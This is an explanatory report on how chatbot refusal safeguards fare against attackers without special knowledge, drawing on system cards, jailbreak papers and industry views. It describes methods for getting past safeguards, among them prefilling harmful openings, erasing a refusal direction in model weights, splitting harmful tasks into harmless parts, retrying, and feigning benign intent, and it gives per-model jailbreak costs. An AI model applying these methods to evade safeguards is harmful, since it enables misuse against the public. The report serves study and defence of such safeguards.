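# How well refusal safeguards in chatbots hold against attackers without special knowledge

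## Refusal safeguards and attackers without special knowledge

Refusal safeguards are the measures that AI companies build into and around their chatbots to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. They include the chatbot's refusals, which are all that most users notice, as well as automated filters, checks on accounts and rules about who may use which version.

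Almost anyone can use these chatbots, so their users include a few people who mean harm. Some of them are experts, but those without expertise are a separate worry because there are many more of them and a chatbot might supply the skill they lack.

### One request on its way through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in plain words, for a program that copies the saved passwords off another person's computer. Much of what outsiders know about how such a request is handled comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released with its GPT-6 Astra model in September. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles such requests in a similar way.

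The company running the chatbot first adds system instructions to the request. These set out how the model should behave in that product, and users normally do not see them. The company can change them easily, without retraining the model, and they can alter its behaviour considerably. OpenAI tested one set of instructions in simulated office work, to address carelessness by the model rather than malicious use. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did something unwanted in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% once its instructions included a policy on when to ask for approval. Because users also supply text, which may conflict with the system instructions, developers train models to give the system instructions priority. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's automated tests of this ranking. Keeping the instructions secret is less important. Anthropic publishes its own and does not mind if a user coaxes Claude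 into revealing them.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests its developer has ruled out, takes effect when the model starts on an answer. For biology, OpenAI's engineers use examples from real traffic and synthetic examples, some of them built from threat scenarios, and add practice against attempts to trick the model. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden phrases, and that tendency may be strong for one wording of a request and weak for another. The password request is blunt enough that the model would almost certainly refuse it. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting, in which the model declines many security questions it would normally answer.

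A classifier is an automated system, separate from the chatbot's model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful, so it does not rely on the model's own judgement. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one picks out conversations that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A reasoning model then works out what kind of threat, if any, an answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside the model as it writes. If these suggest that harmful output is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to let it continue. Anthropic's classifiers for its Fable 5 model also cover both requests and answers, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model instead. Deciding how strict to make a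 classifier is hard because a strict one also stops honest users.

Someone who meets a refusal can try again, and account monitoring is meant to catch repeated attempts. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may put it through deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company can then watch the account more closely, tighten what it blocks, or suspend or ban the user. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous biology answer getting through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored help repeatedly over many steps. Each further question gives the company another chance to notice the attacker. That reasoning seems weaker for the password program, because one good answer might give the thief most of what they need.

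Some people have good reasons to ask for what the safeguards block. A company's security team might ask a chatbot to find weak points in its software, but so might an intruder. Such requests are called dual-use because they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Developers handle them by reserving some access for vetted users. OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has tiers, with stronger vetting for more permissive models. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that required a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. With the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, it completed 92%. Anthropic releases the same underlying model to the public as Fable and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners as Mythos.

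Layered defence means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. AI companies usually call this "defense in depth", as OpenAI does in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). If refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, the classifier adds nothing and one in ten still gets through. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

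### Jailbreaks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Whether one works depends heavily on which safeguards are switched on. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests of Astra without the production classifiers, so the results apply only to refusal training. An attack that succeeded in those tests might well fail against the chatbot the public uses.

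Jailbreaks also differ in how much harmful material they give access to. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it yields only things that the classifiers were blocking out of caution, and narrow if it yields only some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each question. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this general type, and tries to make finding them slow and expensive. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully robust.

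Companies try to find jailbreaks before others do by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours on red-teaming before the launch of Fable 5. Software now does much of the attacking. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, against its own chatbots. For one portion of the Astra work, it estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips just to run the model under attack.

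Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a test counts as successful. OpenAI often reports the share that the model withstood instead. Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a good chance of succeeding eventually, because attackers do not stop at one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, fifty attempts give roughly a 40% chance. Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula, and a person who keeps pasting in the same failed message will probably do worse. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI's tests with conversations of several turns allow the attacker n attempts and pass the model only if it withstands every one.

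### Where "zero-knowledge" comes from

Cato Networks, a company that sells network security, introduced the phrase "zero-knowledge threat actor" on 18 March 2025 in a press release, *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025). In the security trade, a "threat actor" is anyone who carries out attacks. The release announced Cato's first annual threat report, for which a researcher with no experience of writing malware had got three popular chatbots to produce a program that steals passwords from the Chrome browser.

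Cato Networks and its chief security strategist, Etay Maor, describe the "zero-knowledge" attacker differently. On its web page for the *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2025), the company writes "No malware coding expertise needed". Maor's SecurityWeek column, *AI Giving Rise of the ‘Zero-Knowledge’ Threat Actor*, describes people with "no hacking experience or technical expertise". An experienced programmer who has never written malware fits Cato's description but not Maor's.

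In Cato's phrase, "zero knowledge" refers to what the attacker knows at the start. The phrase is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs, a much older idea in cryptography. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true, for instance that she knows a certain password, without the other party learning anything else.

### Three things an attacker may lack

Even attackers without special knowledge know something. Three kinds of knowledge affect whether an attack works, and a person can have any combination of them.

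Domain expertise is knowledge of the harmful task itself. For example, a warehouse clerk who wants to lock his former employer's files lacks domain expertise if he has never written code, even if he has spent many evenings talking chatbots into things. If a chatbot gives him a program, he cannot tell whether it would work.

Jailbreaking skill is knowing how to prompt a model past its safeguards, and people with technical expertise may lack it. For example, a network engineer may understand very well how intruders get into companies but have no idea what else to type after a chatbot refuses her direct request for attack software.

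System knowledge is inside knowledge of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its filters or its rules. Without it, a student who can both program and coax chatbots cannot tell whether an answer broke off halfway because of the model, a classifier or a restriction on his account, so he does not know what to change. Ordinary users nearly always lack this knowledge, but red-teamers often have some of it. Many of OpenAI's red-teamers could read the company's internal safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought (the working it produces before it answers). The private organisations that OpenAI engaged could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI considers this a significant advantage over an attacker outside the company.

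Keeping the three apart changes what a test result means. Refusal training is a real obstacle to a biologist with no jailbreaking skill, who asks plainly and is refused, but if she ever did get an answer, she could spot its mistakes and use it. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology might get pages of text without being able to judge whether any of it is right. A claim that "novices" have beaten a chatbot's safeguards is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they were novices at.

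Anthropic built the same separation into a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One score, "capability gain", measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic ties this score to domain expertise, so help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that only a beginner would find useful. The score falls if the model's output mixes good and bad material that only an expert can sort. Another score, "ease of weaponization", rises as the jailbreak requires less skill with language models. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Anthropic also scores how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique, and gives the highest score to anything already public.

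That last score suggests that attackers can rely on other people's jailbreaking skill. Once a skilled person has published a working method, others can copy it without understanding why it works. Domain expertise is harder to acquire this way, and much of the dispute about how dangerous jailbreaks are concerns whether a chatbot can substitute for it. OpenAI sorts its biological threat models by this kind of expertise. Its High risk level involves a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the next level, Critical, involves an expert pursuing a new one.

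### The gap

A model can refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request and still help someone who rephrases the request or keeps trying. OpenAI's own figures, from separate tests of the models' answers to requests for the most dangerous kinds of biological help, show how much results can differ between these two cases.

| Model | Ordinary refusal test: safe answers | Jailbreak test: attacks withstood |
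|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The columns show results for different requests, not the same requests reworded. The ordinary test mixes real, synthetic and red-team prompts, and not all of them are blunt. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains the older models' low scores. OpenAI also ran this test without the production classifiers. For both reasons, the 10.3% is not the odds of a refusal in ChatGPT. The figures do show that a high score on an ordinary refusal test does not predict how well a model holds up against someone trying to get round its safeguards.

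Astra nearly closes the gap in biology. The improvement doesn't seem to come only from training on familiar attacks, since half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce its training data. Astra withstood 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later the same month, withstood 73.0% of the severe biology attacks.

All of these attacks came from software that was highly skilled at jailbreaking. A person without that skill who just rewords a refused question or asks again the next day is a much weaker attacker, and neither column measures how often such a person succeeds.

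## Why training a model to refuse leaves gaps

A chatbot's developer first trains its model to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer later trains it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a request that gets past the refusal can still draw on it. Requests can get past for several reasons, some of which require much more of an attacker than others.

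### Helpfulness against refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first, competing objectives, is that training rewards the same model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but someone can word a request so that refusing it means disobeying an instruction that looks innocent. The model then can't satisfy every aim, and sometimes it answers instead of refusing. To test this, the researchers changed the wording that created the conflict, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

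The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training is far broader than its refusal training, so the model may have learned to read text in an unusual form that its refusal training never included. It can then interpret a harmful request written in that form but has not been trained to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues had only the access of an ordinary chat user. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of their test requests, including all 32 taken from the developers' own red-teaming. They counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score its accuracy. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, so the percentages are out of date. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98.2% in the biology jailbreak test shows how far a developer can lower attack success rates.

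Wei and colleagues' argument about scale has held up better. Making a model bigger doesn't resolve a conflict between its training aims, and a bigger model may understand more kinds of input that refusal training missed. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that mismatched generalisation persists in a model aligned by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers.

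Attackers don't need system knowledge to exploit these weaknesses, or domain expertise to get an answer out of the model. Exploiting mismatched generalisation takes jailbreaking skill, at least for whoever first finds a form of input that works. Exploiting competing objectives takes less, since even an ordinary-sounding reason for asking can make the model more likely to help.

### Refusals that rest on the opening words

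Models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, opened its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started the base model's answers with a refusing phrase, that rate fell to as low as 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to open with an apology, because it already tends to continue text in a way that fits the opening.

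The same habit works in the other direction. When the answer already began with several tokens of harmful text, the refusal-trained models produced harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never without that opening.

Safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write example answers hardly ever begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful openings that would lead to a penalty, so it isn't trained to recover from them.

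Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) show mathematically, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that the more confident a model already is about the next token, the less training changes it at that point. If the model gives one token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal there is at most a constant times √(2ε), which shrinks towards zero as confidence rises. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, even the base model can predict much of the rest, so most of the learning happens in the opening words. In the two models they measured, the probability of the exact next token settled at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose but well below the near-certainty the proof assumes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces a similar concentration of learning to all the common training methods.

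Qi and colleagues proposed training models on examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust to common exploits. Lyu and colleagues think that how far into an answer the safety training reaches is only part of the problem. Models tend to continue as they have begun, so harmful text can keep going wherever in the answer it starts, even after a long refusal. They want models to learn to break off at any point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model explicitly assess the request before answering, so that the decision no longer depends on an opening apology.

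Qi's and Lyu's measurements come from small models whose weights anyone can download, and they don't establish how shallow the refusals of GPT-6 or Claude are. Who can exploit the weakness depends partly on access to the model, but not on domain expertise. Someone running a downloaded model can write the opening of its answer directly, while a person typing into a chat window usually has to use prompts to get the model to produce that opening, which takes jailbreaking skill.

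### A refusal signal inside the model

While a model reads a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these numbers over harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a "direction", a particular pattern of change in the numbers. When the researchers erased it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. This held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

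Later work has shown that refusal is more complicated than the "single direction" in the 2024 paper's title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal independently, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including dangerous ones, ones too vague to answer and ones that treat the model as a person. The directions differed between sets, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests. Erasing the direction for dangerous requests left many of the other refusals in place. But a simple change to a model's internals can still remove most safety refusals, as the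 2024 paper warned.

Recognising harm is also partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbreak suppressed the refusal while the model's internal state still marked the request as harmful. On GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) puts the similarity between the harm signal and the refusal signal at 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. In the poorly aligned ones, the refusal signal stayed high through most of the working and then dropped abruptly at the end. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. A successful jailbreak may therefore leave the model's recognition of harm intact. This gives some reason to expect that monitors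 reading internal activity could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

Changing these signals directly requires the model's weights. For ChatGPT or Claude, the weights are system knowledge that outsiders don't have. An open model's weights are public, but changing them takes technical ability. Once someone posts an altered copy, others can use it without that ability.

### The same words from different people

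Suppose the owner of a small company has lost the password to its server and asks a chatbot how to get in without it. An intruder who wants to get into the same server sends the same sentence. A filter that reads only the text can't tell the two people apart, so both have the same chance of getting help. Better training can change that chance, but it can't teach the filter to help the owner and refuse the intruder.

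If one in a thousand people asking a question is an attacker, refusing to answer turns away 999 honest people to stop that attacker. That may be worth it for a question about a deadly pathogen, but it is probably absurd for a question about passwords.

Asking people to explain themselves helps only a little. Suppose the owner adds that the server is hers. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that the sender is honest by the ratio

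P(claim | honest sender) / P(claim | intruder).

If honest senders make the claim four times as often as intruders, the claim raises the odds that a sender is honest fourfold. But anyone can easily type it, and once intruders learn that it works, they will type it too, and that ratio of four will fall towards one.

Refusal training pushes models to judge a user's intent, often from wording alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the more neutrally worded request and refused outright the one that sounded more suspicious. An attacker can get help from such a model by wording a request discreetly, while a harmless user who asks bluntly may be refused.

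Exploiting this gap takes neither jailbreaking skill nor knowledge of the system, because the attacker has to do no more than lie, and often doesn't need to do even that. Domain expertise helps somewhat, since an intruder who knows the field will ask the question the way an administrator would. To tell an intruder from an administrator, a company needs information from outside the message, such as the account's history or proof of identity, which the vetted-access programs collect.

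### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and a model that judges each request by itself may not refuse any of them. Similarly, a student whose teacher has banned chatbot essays could ask for arguments on the topic, then for feedback on an outline, then for a better opening sentence, and so on until the chatbot has written nearly everything, even though a tutor would help with any one of these requests.

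Researchers now test for attacks that split up a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of harmful tasks divided into parts that are not harmful instructions on their own but together complete the original task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that such an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the model will answer every part. In that paper's tests, splitting the task produced more misuse than asking outright, though the gain for cybersecurity questions was modest and smaller than for biology.

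Piecing together a harmful request from fragments is difficult even for a model that has all of them in its context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training. Both scored perfectly on safety when a long text stated the harmful request outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments scattered through the text.

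The obvious response is to monitor whole conversations, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes two difficulties. Nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so a developer can't simply tell the monitor what to look for. An attacker can also spread the parts of a harmful task over time and across different tools, so that no single tool receives them all. This weakens OpenAI's hope that a biological attacker's many questions will give it many chances to notice, because although more questions produce more evidence, each piece may look innocent.

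Dividing a task removes the need for jailbreaking skill and system knowledge but increases the need for domain expertise. Someone has to know what the parts are, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the results together. The warehouse clerk who has never written code couldn't do this for a program that locks files, though software might do some of it for him. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* uses a component called the decomposer to divide tasks, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses only tasks that a weak model without safeguards can't complete directly. A weak model might still be able to plan the parts for a strong model to answer without being told their purpose, but the attacker would have to make the result work.

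### Trying again

Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try independently has a 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

That calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of success. A test that reports 2% success gives only an average, and the chance can vary widely between requests. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 more tries after the first add nothing. In general, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in n tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n over all requests, where pᵢ is the chance that request i succeeds on a single try.

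| How the 2% average arises | Requests answered after 1 try | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 2% | 44% |
| One in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 10% |
| One in fifty always succeeds, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

A single-try success rate therefore can't show how much patience is worth to an attacker. Testers have to repeat the requests.

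In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without rewording them or using a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. Over 100 tries, half the requests got at least one answer that a strict automated judge counted as harmful help, though an informal check by hand found about 42%. A cruder judge, which only looked for the absence of refusing phrases, counted all 50 as successes, but some of the replies it accepted were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The model is small and dates from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the gap between one try and a hundred is a good reason to distrust single-try tests.

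Larger experiments have tried to find a general law for how success grows with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that it follows a power law. In the form that later work uses, each doubling of the attempts succeeds on a fixed fraction of the requests that have not yet succeeded. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the fraction is fixed. He tested open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests, with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request for two of the models. In a run scored by a lenient judge, the trend implied that a doubling succeeded on only about 7% of the remaining requests at the start, but on roughly three quarters of them somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts. Biroli explains this by differences between requests. A few have a very low chance of success on each attempt, and after many attempts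 those few determine the result. He suggests that the sudden acceleration others have reported at very large numbers of attempts comes from test sets with too few hard requests.

These results also depend on how answers are scored. A human check confirmed only 14% of the answers that the lenient judge had marked as harmful, against 79% for a stricter judge. Under stricter scoring, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Biroli also made most of his alterations to the numbers that the model receives in place of text, which requires access to the weights. Retyping a question is a much weaker attack, and these curves don't predict how someone doing that would fare.

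Retrying takes no jailbreaking skill or knowledge of the system, but domain expertise helps, because the attacker has to pick the useful answer out of refusals and nonsense. Someone who can't tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one may want several that agree, which is far harder to get. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes success in at least one of several tries from success in all of them. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of two successes in a row is one in 2,500. Retrying is also easy to notice. Even in the simple case where every try has a 2% chance, one answer takes 50 tries on average, so a project that needs five separate answers would take about 250, nearly all of them refused and all available to the company's account monitoring.

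### Reasoning about the rules

Since 2024, OpenAI has changed its refusal training in two ways that address some of these causes. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to two features of the older method. Models had to answer without time to think about difficult requests, and they had to infer the rules from many labelled examples without seeing the rules themselves.

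The newer method teaches the model the text of the safety policy. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and shows it the relevant policy as it answers safety-related requests. The company then removes the policy from these examples and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward good use of that reasoning, as scored by a model that can read the policy.

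Training a model to reason about a request before answering is aimed most directly at mismatched generalisation. A model that first works out what a disguised request means can apply the same rule to it as to the plain version. The opening words of the answer should also matter less, because the model has considered the request before writing them. OpenAI reported that o1, the first model trained this way, did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions.

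Small models trained to reason about safety can still answer the same harmful request safely on one try and unsafely on another. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of other, mostly larger models. The trained models learned to reason about policy but still gave some unsafe answers, which were close to what their base versions would have produced. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. This randomness helps an attacker who retries. The researchers also used it for defense, generating eight answers and keeping the one least like the base model's, which cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, with some loss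 of general ability.

### Safe partial answers

OpenAI's second change, which it calls safe-completion training and introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, deals with the problem of the owner and the intruder. It trains the model to say as much as it can without giving meaningful help to someone who means harm. The model no longer has to judge a person's intent before choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal. The owner and the intruder may then get the same general advice, without the details that would make it dangerous.

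Yuan and colleagues describe the reward as a product, r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. For example, a complete answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, and a safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1. The rewards would then be 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Refusing still gets a higher reward than helping with something dangerous, but the model can now do better than a bare refusal by finding the useful part of an answer that it can safely give.

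Researchers compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on openly malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, the model trained with GPT-5's method was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

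The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This probably matters most for attackers without domain expertise, because a novice can do little with an answer that leaves out quantities and troubleshooting, while an expert may be able to fill in what is missing.

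Safe partial answers withhold useful detail from honest users, including experts. A locked-out owner, for example, gets the same reduced answer as an intruder unless she can prove who she is. Partial answers also do little to stop someone who splits a harmful task into parts, because the policy may allow a complete answer to each part, and the harm appears only when the parts are combined outside the chat.

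## Four views of how much the gaps matter

Security companies, AI developers and outside researchers broadly agree that a determined person can get past refusal training. They disagree about how much harm follows and who should prevent it. Their arguments fall into four groups, though some organisations make more than one.

### Security outside the model

Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security software, argues that a model that looks safe on most benchmarks may give way in a longer conversation. Most safety benchmarks send a model one message and score one reply, but a real attacker who meets a refusal rewords the request, splits it up or works towards it gradually. In a study for Cisco, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. Every model failed against some multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt over a conversation.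 Cisco had already seen the same pattern in eight models with downloadable weights. It concludes that the weakness is general to current models, and that a business using one needs to surround it with filters, monitoring and rules about what each application may do.

Cisco also argues that businesses shouldn't rely on developers' built-in safeguards because these vary between models, mostly favour performance over security, and break easily when someone modifies the model. Conley and Chang found that a setting can matter too, since switching on one Grok model's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-turn failures. People using a product built on that model might never learn whether the mode was on.

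Cato Networks bases its view on its own experiment with the password-stealing program. Maor said the chatbots' safeguards should have blocked the jailbreak but didn't. Cato reasons that malware is now much easier to create, so any business might face attackers who could not have written it before. It therefore urges businesses to plan their own AI security. Maor also wants better safeguards in the chatbots.

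Both companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cisco uses its research to develop and promote AI Defense, a product that filters what goes into and out of AI models, and Cato sells security for company networks.

Conley and Chang tested models without the system instructions and filters of a finished product. Their results are good evidence that a model's own training isn't enough, which Anthropic and OpenAI accept, but much weaker evidence that the developers' classifiers and account monitoring also fail.

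A bank that puts an outside filter around its customer-service chatbot can stop people from misusing that chatbot, but the filter does nothing about a thief who uses his own ChatGPT account to write malware. Against him, the bank depends on the ordinary security of its computers. Cisco's proposal better suits the attacks that *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report* (Maor, Cherny and Simonovich, 2026) describes, in which attackers manipulate AI tools indirectly and exploit people's trust in them.

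### Rare and expensive jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI also think that no model is immune, but they still expect safeguards to prevent most serious misuse. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It compares jailbreaks to the flaws that all ordinary software has. A developer that waited for an unbreakable model might never release one, so Anthropic tries to ensure that the more a jailbreak unlocks, the more effort it takes to find.

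To limit what attackers gain from easy jailbreaks, Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block many requests that resemble harmful ones but are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Someone who gets just past the classifiers then gets help only with requests in the margin, such as a routine security check. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

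Monitoring is meant to deal with jailbreaks that get through. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to attacks. A universal jailbreak that took weeks to develop could therefore stop working soon after an attacker starts using it.

OpenAI also argues that because cybersecurity is dual use, no system can completely prevent misuse without badly hurting defensive work. Some risk therefore has to remain, and OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards to reduce it.

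There is some evidence that models now take longer to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A criminal gang could still easily afford seven hours of a specialist's time, but a model that takes that long to break would probably hold against someone who gives up after a dozen tries.

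However, the difficulty of finding a jailbreak holds back attackers without jailbreaking skill only until somebody publishes one that still works. The argument therefore depends on how quickly developers notice new jailbreaks and respond.

The possible damage from each success also grows as models improve. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems. That ability would be especially useful to someone without the expertise to guide it. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra as a result, and will presumably have to keep strengthening them as its models improve.

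Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from these models, and they benefit from a standard that lets them release a model despite known jailbreaks.

### The weakest model within reach

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, argues that everyone's security depends greatly on the least protected of the leading models, because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another.

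Suppose an attacker would be equally happy with any of n models, and finding a reliable way past the safeguards of model i costs cᵢ. If he knows where to look, he pays only the lowest price:

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. An attacker who can choose among these models therefore needs only about $58, however much more Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards. That cost would rise to about $278 if Grok's developer caught up with them, and to more than $14,000 if Google did too.

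FAR.AI also argues that developers could close these gaps if they chose to invest. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already run defences against each class in their products. Grok and Gemini held up much better on biology than on chemistry or explosives, which suggests that their developers know how to protect a model but haven't done so everywhere. Davies's talk supports the emphasis on investment. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models get smarter.

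Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, used to think attackers would keep the advantage, but he changed his mind after a decade of work on the problem. He explained why in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An attacker who wants detailed help has to get a model to understand a harmful aim and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens, without any monitor detecting it. Gleave thinks defenders can win that contest with existing technology, and that the remaining difficulty is mostly engineering, business and coordination between companies.

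FAR.AI concludes from this that every leading developer should meet a common minimum standard. It has written one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires models to withstand combinations of widely known attacks. Governments could make it a condition of buying AI systems. Timm and colleagues accept that a model could meet the standard and still be insecure, but they argue that a model that fails it lacks protection that its competitors already have. FAR.AI has an interest in others adopting its standard, and large differences between models make a standard seem more urgent.

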